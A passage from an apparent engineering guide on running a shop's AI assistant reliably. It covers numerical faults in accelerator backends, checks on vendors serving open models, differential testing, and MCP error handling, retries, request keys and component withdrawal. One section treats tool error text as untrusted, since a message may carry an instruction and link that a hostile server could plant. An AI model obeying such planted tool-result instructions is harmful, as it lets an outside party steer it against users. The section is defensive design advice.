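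The choice depends on how many different tasks the assistant has. The shop's assistant only looks up orders and pays refunds, so a handful of rules can cover both without losing much. Those rules should decide whether a refund may be paid. The classifier can send a permitted refund to a member of staff, but it should not be able to approve one that a rule has refused.

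## Finding faults that a uniform interface hides

The shop's filters inspect calls and results but can't redo the arithmetic behind them, so a silent fault in the accelerator backend, such as a wrongly multiplied matrix, can pass every filter. Finding such a fault requires computing the answer a second time and comparing the two.

### What the engine can check

At each step of a reply, the backend might return 150,000 scores, one for every token the model could produce next. The engine can check some properties of these scores at almost no cost:

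| Property | Example | How the engine can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | There are 150,000 scores | Count them |
| Type | Each is a 16-bit number | Read the label on the data |
| Presence | None is missing or "not a number" | Scan the list |
| Value | The score for "approved" is 20.05, not 17.30 | Compute it again |

The first three checks catch a backend that fails visibly, but a backend that swaps the scores of two tokens passes them all.

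Even a backend that works correctly doesn't return exactly the right values, because it rounds. Many models use *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are

$$2^4\times 2^{-7}=0.125$$

apart. Suppose the assistant has written "Your refund is", and the exact scores are 20.05 for "approved" and 20.00 for "pending". The nearest available value to both is 20.00, so the scores become equal. An engine set to take the highest score has to break the tie, perhaps by taking the token with the lower number, and may write "pending". No error occurs, and since a model reads its own earlier output, the rest of the reply can change too.

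The effect is smaller if the engine samples at random. With only these two candidates, "approved" has a probability of 51.2% under the exact scores and 50% under the rounded ones.

The order in which a chip adds numbers can also change the result. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 values are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. If the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Two healthy backends can therefore disagree slightly, so an operator can't treat every difference as a fault.

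### Three faults in Anthropic's service

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims to give users the same quality on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded some replies in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing from 4 September |
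| Corrupted output on TPUs | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler fault on TPUs | 25 or 26 August | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share published | Rolled back from 4 September, then a new method |

The first fault was in routing, not arithmetic. The router sent some ordinary requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later.

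Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, a user who makes 50 requests has a 33% chance that at least one is misrouted. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to stay on it, which concentrated the harm on fewer people. Even so, about 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

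The second fault came from a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model computed its scores in bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates the model's operations into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to a 32-bit format to save time. Parts of the program then got different results for which score was highest. With the numbers above, one part might record the maximum as 20.05 while another searched for that value among scores rounded to 20.00 and found no match. Anthropic added a workaround.

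In August 2025 engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a second fault, in a fast routine called *approximate top-k* that finds the most probable tokens without sorting all of them. The routine's designers accepted mistakes among the least probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the routine and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

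### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed them

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first, but these didn't reveal the degradation that users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token in the middle of a benchmark solution may not change the final answer that is scored.

A fault is harder still to detect when it affects only a small share of requests. Suppose a bad server raises the failure rate on a benchmark from 10% to 20%, and 0.8% of requests reach such a server. The overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.08%. Detecting that rise reliably would take more than two million requests before the change and as many after it. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server would never find the fault, because the fault was in the router.

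The user reports were also confusing, since each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change made that day.

Anthropic began investigating in late August after users reported problems. Engineers reduced the compiler fault to a small program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k routine and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision, which it says made the system slightly less efficient. It also wrote evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, added a test for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

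A test that takes little compute could have caught the dropped token by checking that the most probable token is among the candidates the routine returns. This test doesn't need a second chip, but it has to find the maximum separately and at the same precision. It would not have caught the corrupted output, because the wrong token had a high score in that case and the routine correctly included it among the candidates.

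### Weights that stopped training on a MacBook

Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, describes a fault that looked like her own mistake. PyTorch is a library for building and training models, and its MPS backend runs them on the graphics processors in Apple's computers. Simon was training a small model with two layers, an encoder and a decoder. The model's error stopped falling too early, and she spent days adjusting settings before she looked at the weights. The decoder's weights were changing, but the encoder's were still identical to their starting values.

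She worked towards the cause by changing one thing at a time:

1. The encoder was receiving *gradients*, the numbers that tell training how to change each weight, so the fault came later.
2. A simple update rule changed the encoder's weights, but the usual one, Adam, did not.
3. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each gradient and another, $v$, of its square. The encoder's $v$ was zero, which is impossible if its gradients are not.
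4. The same code with the same 32-bit numbers worked on the Mac's ordinary processor.
5. The encoder and decoder differed in how the computer had laid out their weights in memory. Copying the encoder's weights into the normal layout fixed the training.

At one stage, Simon switched to a more precise number format and also moved the work from MPS to the CPU, because MPS doesn't support that format. The fault seemed to go away, which suggested a rounding problem, but the move to the CPU could also have explained it.

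PyTorch normally stores a tensor, which is a grid of numbers, row by row. It can swap the rows and columns without moving the numbers in memory by changing only how it reads them. The resulting tensor is called *non-contiguous* because its rows no longer lie in one continuous stretch of memory. Simon had created the encoder's weights by swapping the decoder's rows and columns, and the Adam optimizer's averages inherited that layout.

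Two of Adam's steps are *in-place* operations, which should write their result over the old values. Given a non-contiguous tensor, the MPS backend computed the result, wrote it to a temporary area and never copied it back. Leaving out a correction for early steps, Adam's update to a weight $w$ is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first failure left $v$ at zero. That alone would have produced an enormous update, about $2\times 10^{10}$ for Simon's largest value, and she would have noticed the fault at once. The second failure discarded the update, so nothing happened.

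PyTorch 2.4 fixed both operations. Simon reports that some random-number operations still had the same fault in PyTorch 2.10 on macOS versions before 15, and she submitted a fix.

A short test could find this kind of fault before anyone trains a model. It runs one operation on both devices, in both layouts:

```python
import torch

def agrees_with_cpu(swap):
    x = torch.randn(3, 4)
    results = []
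    for device in ("cpu", "mps"):
        total = torch.zeros(3, 4, device=device)
        g = x.to(device)
        if swap:
            total, g = total.T, g.T
        total.addcmul_(g, g)      # adds g*g in place
        results.append(total.cpu())
    return torch.allclose(results[0], results[1],
                          rtol=1e-5, atol=1e-6)
```

On a machine with the fault, `agrees_with_cpu(False)` should return true and `agrees_with_cpu(True)` false. A test suite that used only the normal layout would pass.

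### Assumptions about the chip in shared code

A backend can also break when someone changes code shared by every chip. In *A small MPS debugging story*, a PyTorch developer rewrote part of the shared code for slicing tensors. The new code called an internal function directly, bypassing PyTorch's dispatcher, which picks the right version of a function for each device. MPS's own version also sets up information that later steps need, so skipping it broke MPS. Restoring the dispatched call fixed the problem, and the developer planned an automatic check to stop others from bypassing the dispatcher in the same way.

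Code that uses a backend can also depend on behavior specific to one chip. A user's report on PyTorch's forum, *Different results, and -sometimes- all nans*, describes a program that had run on NVIDIA GPUs for several years. On MPS, its input was corrupted before reaching the model, but only when the program used *non-blocking* copies, which let it continue before a copy has finished. The same program worked on a CPU. The report doesn't establish whether the program or the backend was at fault, but either way, years of correct results on NVIDIA GPUs had not shown that the program would work on other chips.

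### Training and inference engines that disagree

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers usually use a fast inference engine such as vLLM to generate the answers and a separate training engine to compute how to change the weights. Both engines load the same weights, but they use different routines, add numbers in different orders and may round differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token.

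*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the token probabilities from a training engine and an inference engine as Qwen3-8B, an open model, solved a competition math problem. The inference engine generated the text, and the training engine recomputed the token probabilities for it. The probabilities clearly differed, and at some positions the most likely token also differed.

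This matters because the training method assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the training engine gives it 0.50. The token then turns up less often than the training engine expects. *FP8-RL* (2026) reports that such gaps can make training unstable or cause it to collapse. A common correction multiplies the token's contribution by the ratio

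$$k=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{infer}}}=\frac{0.50}{0.40}=1.25.$$

The ratios multiply over a whole answer. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the answer's ratio would be about 21,000. Errors in both directions mostly cancel, but a few extreme ratios can still dominate an update, so developers cap them or ignore those tokens. The correction for a single token is also incomplete. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it adjusts the choice of the next token but not the probability of the preceding text.

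Other remedies reduce the disagreement itself:

| Remedy | How it works |
|---|---|
| FP16 in both engines | This 16-bit format has values 0.0156 apart between 16 and 32, so 20.05 and 20.00 stay distinct. It covers a narrower range of sizes than bfloat16 |
| Routing replay | In a model that sends each token through a few of its many parts, the training engine repeats the inference engine's choice of parts |
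| Matching routines | Both engines carry out the same operations in the same order |

Part of the mismatch between training and inference can be a fault in the interface contract. An inference engine may discard unlikely tokens before sampling the next token. If the remaining tokens hold 90% of the probability, one whose original probability was 0.45 now has a probability of 0.50. Both are valid probabilities, so a field that accepts one will accept the other. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the sampler has to report the distribution it drew from.

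Researchers disagree about how much the engines contribute to failed training. *On the Origin and Evolution* treats the numerical gap between them as roughly constant and separates it from a second gap, which grows as training updates the weights beyond the version that generated the answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is a dynamic failure of optimisation, linked to noisy gradients. It proposes taking smaller training steps when answers suddenly become longer, which it identifies as an early warning, and reports that this stabilised training and reduced the disagreement between the engines. This result shows that the course of training affects the size of the gap, but small steps would not necessarily make the engines agree, since they can disagree before training begins.

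Developers can make the gap very small. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, which cites the Chinese company Z.ai's own figures, the two engines' log probabilities agree to about $10^{-7}$ for Z.ai's model GLM-5.3. The shop doesn't train its model, but it faces the same kind of gap whenever it moves the model to a different chip.

### Comparing vendors that serve one model

Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, and many companies sell access to the same one through nearly identical interfaces. After receiving complaints about Kimi K2's tool calls, its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, built a test for the companies that serve the model. The *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and compares the replies with those from Moonshot AI's own service.

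It uses two measures. *Schema accuracy* is the share of a vendor's tool calls that fit the tool's schema. *Trigger similarity* concerns whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as the official service. If $TP$ is the number of requests on which both call a tool, $FP$ the number on which only the vendor does, and $FN$ the number on which only the official service does, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

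The official service doesn't score 100% against itself, because the model samples at random. Repeated runs of the September 2025 version of K2 averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, so Moonshot AI accepts a vendor at 80% or more. The last results for that version date from 15 November 2025 and include:

| Service | Tool calls | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (the baseline) | 1,274 | – | 100% |
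| DeepInfra | 1,365 | At least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | At least 80% | 76.00% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |

A schema check would find nothing wrong with Groq. If the baseline is the 1,274 calls in the first row, Groq's score implies that it called a tool on about 805 of those requests, missed about 470, and made about 240 calls where the official service made none. If the shop's assistant missed a call, it could tell a customer "I've looked into that" without looking up the order, and the host would have no call to validate.

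vLLM had the opposite fault. It called tools on about the right requests, but nearly a quarter of the calls broke the schema. An earlier run had been much worse. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer got only 218 valid calls where the official service made more than 1,200, and traced most of the loss to three mistakes in handling text:

- vLLM didn't pass on a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
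- vLLM converted an empty message into a list, and the model's template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser discarded a whole tool call if its identifier departed slightly from the official format.

The first mistake arose because vLLM, as a security measure, passes a template only the settings that the template's code names, and this code accepted the setting without naming it. After the repairs, valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot AI's own service prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can produce. None of the mistakes involved a chip's arithmetic.

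### Later comparisons

Moonshot AI replaced the verifier with a broader one when it released Kimi K2.6. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd scores people had reported came from wrong sampling settings, so the new verifier tests those first. It then runs tests with images, long mathematical answers and coding tasks. Long answers can expose problems that short tests miss, such as faults in the stored data for earlier tokens and damage from compressing the weights. The whole sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

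Customers can also compare vendors using an independent index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in August 2026. It compares each vendor with a reference copy of the model that Artificial Analysis runs itself. Some vendors of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 22% on tool calling, against 37% for the reference copy. For GLM-5.2, limits on reply length cut the model off before it had finished reasoning, and the vendors with the strictest limits got half the reference's score or less on hard questions. Most vendors of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

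Vendors' results for a later Kimi model, K3, were much closer together. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* listed eleven vendors at 95% to 101% of the reference. Nebius, which had the lowest trigger similarity for K2, was at 100%. The tests and models differ, so this doesn't prove that publishing the K2 results made vendors improve.

A combined score can hide a fault in the one ability a customer needs. The index averages tool calling, hard reasoning and recall from long documents. A vendor that scored 22% instead of 37% on tool calling, but had perfect agreement on the rest, would still get 86%, so the shop should look at the score for tool calls.

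Differences between vendors may also be deliberate. In August 2025 Simon Willison reproduced a chart in which one open model scored from 36.7% to 93.3%, depending on the vendor. The vendor with the lowest score sells highly compressed versions of models, which is a fault only if customers believe they are buying the original.

### A differential test for the shop's backend

A *differential test* runs the same input through two implementations and compares the results. To test its accelerator, the shop can proceed as follows:

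1. Rent a server with a well-established chip and run the published weights on it, at the precision that the model's developer recommends. This is the *reference*. Record every software version and setting.
2. Send both systems the same token numbers, not the same text, so that differences in preparing the prompt can't affect the comparison.
3. Have both score the same fixed reply, and compare their probabilities at every position. If each wrote its own reply, the texts might separate after one token, and the later positions would no longer be comparable.
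4. Repeat the test with different batch sizes, long prompts and long replies, and with every optional function that the shop has enabled. On a Tenstorrent accelerator, this includes both the device's sampler and the host's.
5. Let both systems handle complete conversations from the shop's own test set, and count wrong tool calls and wrong answers.
6. Repeat everything after a change to the engine, the backend, the driver or the settings.

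The reference must not share the fault the shop is looking for. If it also ran on vLLM, all three prompt and parser mistakes with Kimi K2 would affect both sides equally, and their results would agree. Step 5 therefore needs a second reference, such as the developer's own service, which the shop can query with invented customers and orders.

A difference also doesn't show which side is wrong. If the difference is serious, the shop can find out by running the suspect operation on an ordinary processor, which is slow but uses separate code. Simon and Anthropic both used this comparison to locate the faults they were investigating.

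### Setting the tolerance

Healthy systems differ slightly, so the test needs a *tolerance*, the largest difference that it accepts. For a backend's value $b$ and the reference's value $r$, a common form is

$$|b-r|\le \alpha+\beta\,|r|.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the allowed difference for values near zero, and $\beta$ increases it for larger values. For a bfloat16 score near 20, correct rounding alone can cause a difference of 0.0625, so a tighter limit would reject a correct backend.

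The shop can measure how much the outputs normally differ by running the reference at different batch sizes and comparing the results. It can then set the tolerance slightly above those differences and plant faults, such as two swapped scores, to check that the test still catches them. If the test misses the planted faults, the tolerance is too loose.

An average can hide a rare fault. Suppose the two systems normally differ by 0.01 in a token's log probability, but a fault makes them differ by 5 at one position in 1,000. The average difference rises only to about 0.015. The test should also report the largest difference and the share of positions above a high limit, such as 1.

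### How many samples it takes

Counting wrong answers needs many more samples than comparing probabilities, because each conversation yields only a pass or a fail. To tell a failure rate $p_1$ from $p_2$ with 5% significance and 80% power, each side needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

samples. Significance of 5% means that the test raises a false alarm in 1 of 20 comparisons between equally good systems. Power of 80% means that it misses a real difference of the stated size one time in five.

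| Reference fails | Backend fails | Samples on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | About 280 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.1% | About 163,000 |

A run without failures only limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. So 300 trials without a failure only support the claim that the rate is probably below 1%. An assistant with 10,000 conversations a day could still fail in nearly 100 of them.

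Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes a long-document test with 25 questions, each asked ten times. Its 95% confidence intervals are based on the variation between repeats, so they show how precisely the index measures a vendor on those 25 questions but don't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. To reduce that uncertainty, the shop should spend its budget on more conversations before it repeats any.

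### Sampling live traffic

Tests before release can't cover every prompt, and a vendor or an engineer may change something afterwards. The shop can choose 2% of its live replies at random, store the token numbers with the backend's probabilities, and have the reference score them overnight. Random selection also helps against a hostile backend, which could detect a fixed set of test prompts and return correct results only for those. Receipts and orders contain personal data, so the reference should run on machines the shop controls, and the shop should delete each sample after scoring it.

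Each stored reply needs a label for the server, the software version and the settings that produced it. Suppose ten servers share the traffic equally, and nine fail on 1% of conversations while one fails on 2%. The overall rate is 1.1%, and detecting that rise from 1% takes about 163,000 samples on each side of the comparison. Labels make it possible to test the bad server separately, which takes about 2,300. They would also help with a fault like Anthropic's routing error, because the misrouted requests would form their own group.

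Frequent testing produces false alarms. If the shop tests ten servers every day at 5% significance, it can expect one false alarm every two days. Requiring a second test on fresh samples before taking a server out of service reduces false alarms to about one every 40 days, but it also lowers the chance of catching a real fault at the first attempt from 80% to 64%.

At 10,000 replies a day, a 2% sample contains 200 replies, so collecting 2,300 takes nearly 12 days. After a change, the shop can sample half its traffic and collect that many within a day. Comparing token probabilities may reveal a large fault much sooner, since even a short reply contains dozens of tokens.

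### Bit-exact inference

Much of this statistical work is needed because healthy systems can give different outputs for the same input. In *bit-exact* inference, the same input always produces the same output, down to the last binary digit, so a single difference shows that something has changed.

Most engines don't work this way. An engine processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up a sum can depend on the size of the batch, so the scores behind Asha's reply may change slightly with the number of other customers online. *Batch-invariant* routines prevent this by always adding a request's numbers in the same order. *On the Origin and Evolution* lists them among the remedies for disagreement between training and inference engines. *FP8-RL* describes related work that makes results identical however the model is split between chips.

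The main drawback of a bit-exact engine is that it runs slower, because it gives up the fastest routine for each batch. If it handled 30% fewer requests per second, the operator would need about 43% more accelerators for the same traffic. The operator also has to keep every routine, driver and compiler version fixed, and so is less free to change chips, which the common interface was meant to allow. Matching bits across two makers' chips is harder than on one maker's, because both would have to round and add in the same way at every step.

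A bit-exact backend can also be consistently wrong. Simon's encoder stayed frozen every time she trained it, and repeating a run on the same backend would have reproduced the fault. A bit-exact system therefore still needs a differential test against separate code.

The shop can limit the expense by serving customers in the fast mode and running its tests in the bit-exact mode, if the engine has one. If the bit-exact mode takes twice the computing time, replaying 2% of replies would add 4% to the shop's computing bill. A reply that differed between two replays on the same software would be evidence of a faulty chip or an unrecorded change.

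## Handling failures and withdrawing a component

Suppose the refund server stops responding while Asha waits for her £20. The host has to determine what to report to the model, whether to retry and, if the failure continues, whether to stop using the server. If it handles the failure badly, it can pay Asha twice or freeze the assistant for every other customer.

### Two kinds of error in MCP

The Model Context Protocol separates errors in a request from errors that occur while a tool carries it out:

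| | Protocol error | Tool execution error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | An unknown tool, a malformed request or a server fault | A failed outside service, an invalid date or a broken business rule |
| How it arrives | As an error message with a code, such as −32602 | As an ordinary result marked `isError: true` |
| Does the host give it to the model? | It may | It should |

The last row differs because a model can usually correct an invalid date but can rarely repair a malformed message. Execution errors are returned as results, so a host that checks only for error codes would record a failed refund as a success.

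The host needs another category for calls whose outcome is unknown, such as a refund request followed by a dropped connection. The host can release the £20 it reserved if the refund is refused, but not if the outcome is unknown, because the refund may have gone through.

### Error text as untrusted input

Error text comes from the vendor, so it deserves no more trust than any other result. Ngoroth's *API Access Revoked*, a post on the forum of the project management software company Asana, reports an error from the company's MCP tools. The message said that Asana had revoked the user's access because of "unusual activity" and told the reader to visit a help site and talk to a chatbot. The user's personal access token still worked, and Asana's staff replied that they were investigating a technical issue with the server.

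This message came from an honest vendor, but it probably gave the wrong cause. It also contained an instruction and a link, and a model with web access might have followed both. A hostile server could put a different link in the same place.

A host that follows the protocol's advice to pass execution errors to the model should therefore filter them first. The shop's host can replace each error with one of a few messages that the shop wrote, such as "the amount exceeds the remaining balance" or "a member of staff will handle this refund", and keep the vendor's text in a log for people to read. The model loses some detail that might have helped it correct a call. That loss would matter more for a coding agent than for the shop's assistant, whose refund tool has only two fields.

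### Choosing a timeout

A timeout limits how long the host waits, but it doesn't stop the server's work. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool whose 15-second timeout was too short and expired while the tool was still entering text. It also describes a stream of results that continued after a program sent a command to stop it.

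The shop can set the timeout from measured response times. If 99.9% of refund calls finish within 4 seconds, a 10-second timeout will rarely cut off a healthy call. The whole task also needs a deadline, because twenty calls that each take just under 10 seconds would keep a customer waiting for more than three minutes.

### What retries can and cannot repair

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If each of twenty calls succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

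$$0.99^{20}\approx 0.82.$$

With one retry, a call fails only if both attempts fail, so the chance rises to

$$(1-0.01^2)^{20}\approx 0.998.$$

This holds only if the second attempt still has a 99% chance of succeeding after the first has failed. If half of the failures come from faults that persist through the retry, about 0.5% of calls still fail, and the task succeeds about 90% of the time.

An outage is a lasting fault. On 18 November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted a storage service that Asana's tool server relies on. According to Asana, about 100 users got errors or couldn't reach the server over three hours. Retrying after a few seconds would often have failed for the same reason.

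Retries also add traffic when a server is least able to handle it. If the host, the gateway and a client library each make up to three attempts, one request can turn into $3^3=27$. Only one layer should retry. It should wait longer each time, such as 1, 2 and then 4 seconds, plus a random fraction so that many hosts don't retry at the same moment. It should not retry a refusal, because the same invalid request will fail again.

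### How a retried refund pays twice

A retry can do harm if the first attempt worked and only the reply was lost:

1. The host asks the server to refund £20 on Asha's order.
2. The server pays, but the connection drops before its reply arrives.
3. The host times out and sends the request again.
4. The server treats it as a new request and pays another £20.

The ownership and balance checks might not prevent this. Asha's order cost £40, so a second £20 is still within the balance, and an automatic retry may skip those checks.

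The remedy is a *request key*, a unique identifier for one intended action. The host creates the key before the first attempt, stores it with the reservation and sends the same key with every retry:

```json
{
  "order_number": "ORD-10000017",
  "amount_pence": 2000,
  "request_key": "b81e6c02-7d4f-4f0a-9a53-2c6e1f0d9b77"
}
```

The vendor has to add this field to its schema, and the host fills it in without showing it to the model. The server then handles each request by its key:

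| What the server finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A new key | Records the key and the details, pays, and saves the reply |
| A known key with the same details | Returns the saved reply without paying |
| A known key with a different order or amount | Rejects the request |
| A known key whose payment is unfinished | Reports the refund as pending |

The database must reject duplicate keys, or two attempts that arrive together could both count as new. If the server crashes after recording the key but before saving the reply, it has to check the outcome with the payment provider, which it can do safely if it sent the provider the same key.

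Each Model Context Protocol request has an identifier, but it can't serve as the key because the protocol requires a different identifier when the client repeats a call after the server asks for more input. A key calculated from the order number and amount would also fail. If Asha's second shirt were torn too, her legitimate second refund of £20 would have the same key as the first, and the server would not pay it.

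The server must also keep keys for longer than anyone might wait before retrying. If it deletes them after a day and an employee repeats the request after two, the shop pays the refund twice. If a vendor doesn't support keys, the host should never repeat a refund automatically. It can look up the order's payment status or leave the case to staff.

### Circuit breakers and separate pools

A *circuit breaker* is a part of the host that stops calls to a component after repeated failures. Calls pass normally while the breaker is closed. After, say, five timeouts in a row, it opens, and further calls fail at once instead of each waiting 10 seconds to time out. After 30 seconds it lets one trial call through. It closes if that call succeeds and otherwise stays open. The trial call should be a harmless lookup, never an action such as issuing a customer's refund.

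The circuit breaker should count timeouts and server faults but not refused requests. Otherwise a customer could switch off lookups for everyone by typing five invalid order numbers.

Five timeouts can still tie up a host that shares its resources among all components. The average number of calls in progress, $N$, is the rate at which they arrive, $\lambda$, multiplied by the time each one takes, $W$:

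$$N=\lambda W.$$

On a busy sale day the host might send two lookups a second. If each takes half a second, one is in progress on average. If the server hangs and each call waits for its 10-second timeout, the average rises to 20. A host with 20 *workers*, each handling one call at a time, would have none left to convert a receipt. If lookups have a separate pool of six workers, the other 14 stay free. Refunds need their own pool too, so that stuck lookups can't delay them.

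### Faults in real tool servers

Two studies from 2026 classified the faults that developers of MCP servers report on GitHub. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) began with 3,282 bug reports from 279 repositories that use MCP's Python developer kit. They found 407 that concerned MCP and gave them 419 labels, since some reports described several faults. Owotogbe and colleagues drew on 473 repositories in any programming language and confirmed 833 faults that occurred while a server was running.

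| Study | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taraghi and colleagues | Tools and their connections to outside services | 31.74% |
| | Connection between server and host | 28.64% |
| | The server's own setup | 27.45% |
| | Documentation | 6.92% |
| | General programming | 5.25% |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | Tools | 23.0% |
| | Data and schemas | 17.6% |
| | State and configuration | About 17% |
| | Eight other categories together | About 42% |

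The shares are not directly comparable because Owotogbe and colleagues excluded 489 reports about building software or its environment, whereas Taraghi and colleagues count many such faults under the server's setup. Neither study measures how often servers fail in use. Owotogbe and colleagues chose the 200 repositories with the most fault reports, and developers may fix many faults without reporting them.

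Faults in handling tools' responses appear more common in surveys of developers than in the labels. They account for only 18 of the 419 labels, but two-thirds of the developers whom Taraghi and colleagues surveyed had encountered them. In the other survey, 67% of 55 developers had seen a result fail to return correctly. That survey's abstract gives an average of 20 out of 27 fault types per developer, which needs correcting because the percentages in the results imply about 12. The questionnaire originally listed 45 types, and an average of 20 out of 45 would fit those percentages.

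In both studies, some tools reported success when the operation had failed. Owotogbe and colleagues compare this to *gray failure* in distributed systems, where a system looks healthy but its service is degraded. A circuit breaker won't open for such a fault and the host won't retry, so the shop relies on checking the payment provider's records.

Many connection faults are ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong file path, a missing environment variable or two sides that expect different kinds of connection. One server disrupted its own connection by printing ordinary command output into the channel reserved for protocol messages. The shop can catch most such mistakes by running a trial lookup after every configuration change, before customers use the new version.

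### Withdrawing a component, step by step

If failures continue, or someone suspects an attack, the shop has to take the component out of service. For the refund server the order is:

1. **Stop new calls.** The host checks a switch for each component before every call, so an employee can turn one off without restarting the assistant. The host keeps a list of refunds whose outcome is unknown.
2. **Revoke the tokens.** The shop has to cancel each token at the service that issued it, because deleting its own copy leaves a stolen copy working.
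3. **Preserve the logs.** Somebody copies the records of the host, the gateway and the refund service before anyone rebuilds a container, and asks the vendor to keep its own.
4. **Find the affected users.** The logs should show which customers' orders went to the vendor during the period, and which refunds need checking.
5. **Switch to the fallback.** Staff pay refunds by hand, and the assistant tells customers to expect a delay.
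6. **Set conditions for return.** The vendor explains the cause and the fix, the shop repeats its contract tests and issues new tokens, and a small share of requests goes through first.

The first two steps should take minutes, and the fallback can start alongside them. The employee on duty needs permission to begin without a meeting, since an unnecessary withdrawal only means handling refunds manually for some hours. The document converter is simpler to withdraw because it has no credentials and the assistant can ask for an order number instead of a receipt. The reference server that the shop rented for its tests can take over from the accelerator backend if it has enough capacity.

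### Asana's tool server, June 2025

Asana opened its MCP server to customers on 1 May 2025. On 4 June the company found a bug that could have let MCP users see data from other organisations, and it took the server offline from 5 to 17 June, as Jessica Lyons reported in The Register. The bug may have been present for 34 days before Asana found it, but the company withdrew the server within about a day.

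The exposed data could include tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files. Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers and contacted them, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). It advised them to review their logs. There was no outside attacker. The separation between customers failed inside Asana's server, so a sandbox on a customer's side could not have helped.

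Customers could have reduced their risk by connecting accounts with fewer permissions. In the disclosure that UpGuard (2025) quotes, Asana wrote that the exposure extended only to objects within the MCP user's permissions. A company that connected an account with access to three projects probably had less at risk than one that connected an administrator's account.

Asana's public status notice would have given an operator no reason to look for exposed data. The copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) is titled "MCP Maintenance" and lists the severity as "minor".

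Before reopening its MCP server, Asana reset every connection to it, so customers had to reconnect by hand, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025). This was inconvenient, but it prevented connections made before the fix from resuming automatically.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, is a chatbot for company websites. Customers connected it to other services, including Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records. An attacker stole the tokens for those connections.

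Most of the dates below come from notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Google and its security firm Mandiant, gives the 20 and 28 August dates. SecurityWeek reported the 7 September date.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
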